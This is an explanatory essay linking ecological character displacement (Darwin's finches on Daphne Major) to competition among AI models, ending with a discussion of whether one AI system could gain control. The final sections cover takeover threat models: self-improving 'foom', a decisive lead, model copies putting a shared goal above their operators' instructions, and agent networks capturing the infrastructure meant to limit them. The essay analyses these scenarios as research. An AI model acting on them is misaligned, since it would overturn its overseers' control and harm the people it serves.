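Competition can also make species more alike. Germain, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Moving Character Displacement beyond Characters Using Contemporary Coexistence Theory*, explain that a weaker competitor may do better by becoming more like a stronger one that uses the local resources well. They cite weasel species whose teeth are more similar where they live together. In Chesson's terms, a species can survive by reducing its overlap with a rival or the rival's fitness advantage. If the overlap is 0.8 and the rival is 1.5 times as fit, the weaker species can persist by reducing the overlap below 0.67 or the fitness ratio below 1.25.

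### Finches on Daphne Major

In 1956 William Brown and E. O. Wilson introduced the term character displacement for a pattern in which two species differ more where they live together than where they live apart. One of their examples was a pair of Asian nuthatches with different beaks in their shared range. But this pattern can have other causes. Food may differ between the places, or perhaps only species that already differed could settle together. In 1975 Peter Grant argued that gradual geographic variation could explain much of the difference in the nuthatches' beaks.

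Grant and his wife Rosemary later observed the process as it happened on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of 0.34 square kilometres. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) reports that two female and three male large ground finches founded a breeding population there in late 1982. Large ground finches weigh about 30 grams, while the resident medium ground finches weigh about 18 grams. The large finches live mainly on *Tribulus* seeds, which have a hard, woody casing. Medium finches with large beaks can open the casing but take three times as long, and the smallest never try.

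For two decades there were too few large finches to have much effect. Their numbers reached about 350 in 2003, and then two dry years stopped both species from breeding. By 2004 food was very scarce. Researchers watched at least 90 large finches for several minutes each, and none got seeds from more than two pieces of *Tribulus* fruit. In the 1970s, birds watched for the same length of time had fed on 9 to 22 pieces.

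The rival had no established population during an earlier drought, in 1977, so that drought serves as a comparison. The table shows how much medium finches' average beak size changed, in standard deviations, from the birds alive before selection to the survivors.

| | 1977 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 24 mm | 25 mm |
| Large finches on the island | 2 to 14 visitors | About 150 residents |
| Change among males | +0.80 | −1.02 |
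| Change among females | +0.74 | −0.92 |

When small seeds ran out in 1977, large-beaked birds survived by opening *Tribulus*. In 2004 the large finches had helped use up the *Tribulus*, and small-beaked birds survived better. The next generation's beaks were on average 0.70 standard deviations smaller, within the 0.66 to 1.00 that Grant and Grant predicted from the strength of selection and the heritability of beak size. *A beak size locus in Darwin’s finches facilitated character displacement* (2016) links the change to a stretch of DNA containing the gene *HMGA2*. Genotypes associated with large beaks had a selective disadvantage of 0.59, where 1 would mean that no bird with them survived or reproduced.

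The feeding records are consistent with a trade-off. In 2004 small seeds made up 80 percent of the medium finches' recorded meals but under 5 percent of the large finches'. A large finch also needs about twice as much food a day, so small seeds may provide too little food for the effort of eating them. The large finches also fared badly, and only 13 remained by 2005. But nobody recorded what the surviving medium finches ate as the drought went on, and Grant and Grant say replicated experiments are still needed to establish that competition caused the change.

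### How many cases are proven

In 1992, Dolph Schluter and Don McPhail set out six criteria for proving a case of character displacement. A Fresno State lecture, *Character Displacement*, gives a similar list and credits it to Mark Taper and Ted Case.

1. The species differ more where they live together than where they live apart, by a statistically significant amount.
2. The differences are genetic.
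3. The differences evolved in place and did not come from founders that already differed.
4. The trait affects which resources the animals use.
5. The species compete for those resources, and they compete more when their traits are more similar.
6. Differences in the resources available in each place do not explain the pattern.

Stuart and Losos (2013), in *Ecological character displacement*, reviewed 144 cases and found only nine (about 6 percent) strong examples that ruled out other explanations. According to Germain and colleagues, researchers have most often failed to show that the trait change altered the strength of competition.

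The low count doesn't mean that character displacement is rare, because most studies never tested every alternative. Germain and colleagues think the usual methods miss cases because researchers may measure the wrong trait or average together populations that diverged in different ways. In one study of plants, only two of 11 traits differed more where the species lived together. Germain and colleagues propose measuring competition directly, by putting a few individuals of one species among many of another and measuring how fast the few multiply. If the species have diverged to avoid competition, populations that evolved together should suppress each other less than populations that evolved apart.

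### Competing language models in a word game

Companies can choose to do something different, so they can diverge without inherited variation. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models a case in which they benefit from doing so. Several players use AI to produce an answer, such as an advertisement or a picture, and an answer is worth less to each player if others give the same one.

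Suppose that two players can each give one of two answers, worth 3 and 2, and that players who give the same answer split its value. If both always choose the better answer, each earns 1.5, so either could gain by switching to the other answer and earning 2. They settle on choosing the better answer with probability p, where both choices pay the same on average:

3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2)

This gives p = 0.8 and average earnings of 1.8. A player with no competitors would always choose the better answer, and p approaches 0.6, the better answer's share of the total value, as the number of competitors grows. Raghavan proves that adding players never makes the answers less diverse when everyone uses the same AI tool. In the proof, players can change how often the tool gives each answer but not the order in which it ranks them.

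Raghavan used the game Scattergories to test whether players would also choose different tools. In the game, players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, such as a fish starting with S. Each simulated player chose a language model and its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. Players who gave the same valid answer shared the point. The experiment used six small open models, 25 combinations of letter and category, and up to 15 players.

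A single player did best with Llama 3.1, which gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Phi-3.5. When there were many players, most chose Phi-3.5. At high temperatures, much of the extra variety in Llama 3.1's answers came from wrong answers, while Phi-3.5 could produce more answers that were both different and valid.

In every pair of models tested, both models attracted some players once there were enough players. Even Llama 3.2 did, although it performed worse than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition when all players used the same model. Players who give the same answer split the point, so if ten players answer "salmon", each earns a tenth of a point. A player whose model gives a valid answer that nobody else gives, even if it does so only 40 percent of the time, would earn four times as much on average.

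Raghavan found a similar pattern with four image models that generated app icons from written descriptions. The player whose icon came closest to the real one won everything. The model with the best average match did not drive out the other models, because they sometimes produced a closer match.

### A reward for difference

These results depend on players earning more for unusual answers and on the models having different gaps in what they can produce; they don't require a trade-off in the models. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama 3.1 had to lose variety to become more accurate. Raghavan suggests that extensive refinement after pretraining may have reduced its variety, but did not test this. The six models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't hold resources equal.

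A perfect tool in this model is one that ranks all possible answers by value. Raghavan proves that such a tool can always hold the entire market, whatever other tools exist. Players would still give different answers, because they could raise the temperature, even if they all used one company's product. For any imperfect tool, some possible rival would win a share if there were enough players. None of the six models was close enough to perfect to hold the market alone.

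Raghavan restricts the theory to markets where similarity reduces what producers earn. An advertising slogan, for example, loses value if a competitor uses the same one. In other markets, users have no such reason to avoid the most accurate model. A correction to a computer program works just as well if another company receives an identical one. The theory also leaves out prices, which can keep a less capable system in use.

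### Learners that specialize by winning

In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) simulated eight competing learners that started out identical. In each of 500 rounds, they faced one of several conditions, such as a rising or falling market, and each chose one of five forecasting methods. Only the learner with the best result updated its beliefs about which method works, and it also increased its recorded preference for that round's condition.

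Li measured specialization on a scale from 0, for a learner with equal preferences for all conditions, to 1, for a learner with a single preference. When learners received a bonus in their preferred condition, which directly rewards specialization, the average across six domains, including weather, traffic and cryptocurrency prices, was 0.747. Without the bonus the average was 0.329, compared with 0.127 for learners that chose methods at random. With four conditions, a score of 0.33 corresponds to a preference of about 70 percent for one condition and 10 percent for each of the others.

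Differences could arise without the bonus because only winners learn. A learner that wins a few early rounds in a rising market learns which methods work there, while the others learn nothing and fall further behind. AI developers, however, can learn from a rival's advance by imitating it.

Li also built a trade-off into the simulation by choosing forecasting methods that suit different conditions, so no method is best in all of them. The learners don't face this trade-off, because each keeps separate beliefs about every condition. One learner could in principle discover the best method for each condition and become a generalist.

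Li reports that the specialized populations performed 26.5 percent better than populations in which every learner used the same single method. A fairer test of coexistence would compare them with one learner that switches to the best method for each condition, and Li acknowledges that the paper lacks this comparison. It is also unclear how directly the results reflect real forecasting. The paper lists more than 145,000 real records, but its worked example takes rewards from a preset table of how well each method suits each condition, with random noise added.

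### The claim about national AI projects

Governments have been paying for AI models that suit their own languages and laws. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) compares this to character displacement and predicts many regional models instead of one dominant global model. Its examples include Sarvam AI's models for India's 22 official languages and OpenEuroLLM, which is developing models for the EU's 24.

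Baciak and colleagues support the prediction with a formula that scores a model on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local requirements. Each kind of customer weights these factors differently, so each has a different ideal model. The paper puts the ideal size at about 140 billion parameters for a Silicon Valley startup, 45 billion for a regulated institution in the EU, and 23 billion for a government in an emerging market with a tight budget. These figures are illustrative, and the paper leaves estimating the weights from data such as purchasing records to future work.

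They didn't measure whether any national model changed because of competition with a foreign one. Different languages and regulations would produce different models even if the developers never competed, just as different seeds on two islands could lead to birds with different beaks. The last of the six criteria for character displacement is meant to rule out this explanation. A better test would compare a national model's abilities before and after a strong foreign model entered its market.

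National projects could still keep several developers in business. A government can require its agencies to use a domestic model even if a foreign one is better at every task and cheaper. That protection comes from law or public money, so it would last only as long as the government maintained it.

### What customers use

Baciak and colleagues also say that leading AI companies already occupy different niches, such as open and closed models or consumer and business customers, but they offer no usage data. Other data show clear differences in how people use the main products. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified 4.2 percent of messages from consumer accounts as programming. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that computer and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of conversations on its Claude website. In January 2026 it reported a share of about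 a third on the website and nearly half among businesses that connect their own software to Claude. The two companies classify conversations differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Business spending shows a similar difference. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of companies' spending on access to language models, and 54 percent in coding. It estimated OpenAI's share at 27 percent overall and 21 percent in coding.

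OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, published an analysis of its traffic in December 2025. Claude had accounted for more than 60 percent of programming use for most of the year, while DeepSeek's models were used mainly for role-play and casual conversation. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so these differences probably reflect preferences more than contracts. But its customers are not typical of all AI users, many of whom buy directly from the company that makes the model.

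Many businesses use several models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology executives in 2025 and found that 37 percent were using five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. In its early 2026 survey, 81 percent were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68 percent less than a year before, though companies may not rely on the models they test. Some buyers said they choose different models for different tasks, but a company might also keep a second supplier as a backup or to negotiate a lower price.

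All of these products are general models, so the data provide little evidence about whether narrow specialists can survive beside them. The differences in use may come from marketing and habit as much as from ability. For example, ChatGPT became popular with the public early, while Anthropic concentrated on programmers. Neither fact shows that one company gave up a task because the other was better at it.

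The leading AI companies have converged on coding. Programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025 to more than half by late that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. In November 2025, Claude's share of programming on OpenRouter fell below 60 percent for the first time in the period OpenRouter analysed. Baciak and colleagues note that by late 2025 the leading models scored within about ten points of each other on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Models with similar overall scores can still have different strengths, but a large and growing market for coding gives every developer a reason to improve at it.

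## Without trade-offs, would a single AI system end up in control?

The leading AI companies all sell general models, and several have converged on coding. If they kept converging until one model was best at everything, including cost, then by premise 1 that model would displace the others. But it could still have many owners, who could use it against one another.

Competitive exclusion leaves one kind of competitor, which may have any number of members. Each of Park's flour beetle experiments ended with a single species, but that species was still a population of separate beetles, and no beetle controlled the rest.

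### What counts as one competitor

In ecology a type is usually a species or a strain, but in AI it could refer to at least four things. Having only one type left would mean something different for each.

| Competitor | What it is | If only one were left |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | The parameter values of one trained model | Everyone would use the same model, perhaps for conflicting purposes |
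| Line of models | A series such as Claude or GPT, in which newer models replace older ones | Every model in use would come from one series, though several organisations might run them |
| Developer | A company or laboratory that trains models | One organisation would make every model, whether that meant one model or hundreds |
| Running agent | A copy of a model at work, with its own instructions, memory and permissions | One agent would do everything |

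Sets of weights often disappear because developers retire old models. Two running agents with identical weights can have opposing goals, for example when one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller. Premises 2 and 3 are mostly about sets of weights, while step 5 is about whoever controls the running agents.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is best at everything, and five governments run it in their own data centres, each with a fifth of the world's compute. Each government gives its copies its own instructions and guards its own machines. Although no other model is in use, no government can overrule the other four, so there is no singleton.

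Now suppose trade-offs are severe, and 50 specialized systems each do one task better than any general model could. One company owns all 50 and can change or switch off any of them. This world has many kinds of AI, but the company holds all the power that comes from AI.

Ecologists and economists both measure diversity by adding up the squares of the competitors' shares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is an effective number of competitors, which equals the actual number when all shares are equal.

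| Case | Effective number of models | Effective number of owners |
|---|---|---|
| One model, five governments with equal compute | 1 | 5 |
| One model, one government with 60 percent of the compute and four with 10 percent each | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fifty equally used specialists, one company | 50 | 1 |

Shares are only a rough guide to power. The five governments could lose control if their copies of the model prioritized a common goal over their instructions. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to cover this, since he allows that separate individuals or cultures with the same basic values could together form a singleton. But the company with 50 specialists isn't a singleton if a government can still tax it, regulate it or seize its computers.

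### How large a lead would give control

Several powers can persist without any trade-off between skills if being rare is an advantage, if distance separates them, if each depends on something another supplies, or if law stops one from absorbing the rest. None of these conditions requires specialists to be better at anything. The outcome then depends on whether one power could get far enough ahead to overcome these protections.

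Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend towards larger organisations, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. He says better surveillance could make a singleton easier to create, though cryptography might make some kinds harder. The need to prevent arms races could win it public support. A breakthrough in AI could also produce a singleton, because whoever gained a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up.

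This argument hardly depends on trade-offs, because the leader's advantage could lie in one general system or in a large collection of specialists. It also requires the leader to have much more than a slightly better model. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking or strategic planning only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

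*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases a reply on this definition. It distinguishes superpowers from "supercapabilities", which are abilities that are enormous by today's standards but that several rivals might have at once. It argues that very advanced AI would bring supercapabilities, but would bring a superpower only if others lagged far behind. For example, if one system produces ten times as much as each of its 20 rivals, the rivals together still produce twice as much as it does. A type that is best at everything can exclude its competitors from a market without being able to overpower them.

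Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has argued that a single AI system could get far enough ahead to end up in control. Robin Hanson, an economist, took the opposite side in an online debate with him in late 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability", which he and others call "foom". He meant that an AI would improve itself, use its new abilities to make further improvements, and within weeks or hours become far more intelligent than anything else around.

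Whether this process keeps going depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. If the number is 0.9 on average, 100 initial improvements lead to about 1,000 in total, and then progress stops. If it is 1.1, there is no such limit.

How much a head start matters depends on how fast AI systems improve. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its system would be about 19 percent more capable than the rival's if ability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times as capable if ability doubles every week.

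Yudkowsky's prediction requires that skill at improving AI carry over to other areas, or at least help the system acquire other skills. The prediction could hold even under a strict trade-off between breadth and specialized performance, because a system with vastly more resources could still beat every specialist, as the best-funded model did in the earlier example of maths and law. It would fail if rivals could copy each improvement before the leader made the next, even if one design were best at everything.

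### Many parts and many firms

Hanson expected a more gradual change. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. He thought innovations were rarely "lumpy", meaning large enough to account for much of the total progress on their own. A developer who makes one small advance still needs thousands of others, most of which come from elsewhere.

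After Drexler's report appeared, Hanson returned to the subject in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which asked whether tasks are lumpy too, so that one system has to do many of them together. He compared this to a firm's decision to make something itself or buy it. A firm does better to make things itself when they have to fit closely with its main decisions or are hard to specify in a contract. Without such reasons, he argued, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars no longer expect unregulated markets to end up with a few giant companies.

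Hanson's argument requires breadth to have some disadvantage, but this can be the difficulty of managing a broad organisation. A model might do law and chemistry equally well, while a company running both a law firm and a chemical plant did badly. If breadth did not put one model at a disadvantage, many small firms could still use it, but they would all depend on its supplier. Economies of scale in training large models make this dependence more plausible than it was in 2008.

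Drexler makes a stronger assumption about trade-offs. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence takes the form of many services with bounded tasks, including the service of developing new services. He compares them to vehicles, noting that a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. Abilities that a task doesn't require take resources to build and run, so a developer who optimises a system for that task and takes those resources into account will leave the extra abilities out.

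Drexler also argues that specialists can learn in parallel. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so one system can learn chemistry while another learns finance, and combining the two would bring little benefit. But a bounded task can benefit from broad knowledge. Drexler's own example is translation, which could improve with a deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. General language models have since extended this well beyond translation, because the knowledge that helps them translate also helps them write programs and answer medical questions. His argument from cost still applies when a small system can do a job well enough.

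Critics objected that a single system would eventually outcompete separate services. Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who agreed that separate services would probably come first because they need less compute. But Shah expected one general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it, since systems that learn a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems that engineers had divided into parts. Another critic argued that if many services need similar abilities, unifying them would be more efficient. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related worry, held by Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen, that competing organisations would have strong incentives to make a specialized tool more general so that it could help them with more tasks.

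Hanson replied that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that larger ones will need more. Later developments partly support both sides. General models have taken over many tasks that once had their own systems, but some developers build those models by merging separately trained specialists. This internal structure doesn't divide power, though, because the same company usually owns all the parts.

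Drexler thinks that automating AI research is compatible with either centralised or decentralised development, and he doesn't claim that having many separate AI services would spread power among many groups. If progress accelerates and the best tools are private, one group could pull far ahead of the others while still organising its work as thousands of separate services. He suggests that policymakers might prefer to divide complementary abilities among organisations so that the organisations depend on one another. This political choice could keep power divided even if one organisation were able to do everything itself.

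### General ability from a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop Drexler's idea further in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to do any task that humans can routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that AGI may first emerge from a network of agents, none of which is general by itself.

They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent plans the work and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first combines the results. The network can produce the report even if no single agent could.

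The hypothesis relies mainly on trade-offs in cost. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a leading model is too expensive for most tasks, and that even if it became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. The medical test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less than two medical models is a counterexample, although a different specialist might have done better. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a trade-off outside the model. The software that developers build around an agent to guide it through one kind of work may make it worse at other kinds.

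But the agents in a patchwork could also be copies of one model with different tools and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues think this could make them easier to coordinate, because copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. A network can therefore divide labour even if only one set of weights remains in use.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) gives a reason why agents might divide their work even if they all have the same skills. Agents that share a codebase or a list of tasks get in each other's way when they do the same thing, so they gain by doing different things. In its theoretical model, simple agents can sustain only a few roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, while more capable agents can sustain more. An operator could also make a group suddenly much more capable just by improving how its members communicate, and testing each agent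 separately would not detect the change.

The hypothesis is that a network of models will reach general ability before any single model does, so it becomes less likely as single models improve. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. METR, which made those measurements, estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Completing a long task is still far from doing everything people do, and better models would also improve a network made up of them.

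### When a network acts as one agent

Specialists that survive don't keep power divided if they work together as a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen, and cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group such as a corporation can have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* also warns that a system of specialized tools might behave like an agent even if none of the tools does so alone.

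Drexler argues that a set of services is not automatically one agent. Someone dealing with several agents can choose which to approach and can ask one to criticise another's plan, neither of which is possible with a truly single agent. He adds that there is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | A | B | C |
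| Finance | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

Two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they decide by majority vote, the network has no consistent preference, even though each member does. But the problem disappears if one service makes the final decision, and a network designed to get things done would probably have such a rule. Drexler accepts that people could deliberately combine services into a single agent, and that selection pressures could produce one by accident.

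If the planning agent in the financial report network sets the goal and its owner can replace the other three agents at will, an outsider is in effect dealing with one agent. The network is closer to a market if the other three belong to separate companies that can refuse work or sell to a competitor. The agents' skills, and any trade-offs between them, could be the same in both cases.

Even a network that acts as one agent is a singleton only if no rival can challenge it. To prevent such a singleton, Tomašev and colleagues propose limits on how much compute and power any agent, owner, coordinating system or group of agents can accumulate. They recognise that enforcing these limits requires some central infrastructure, which people or the network itself could capture and use as a weapon.
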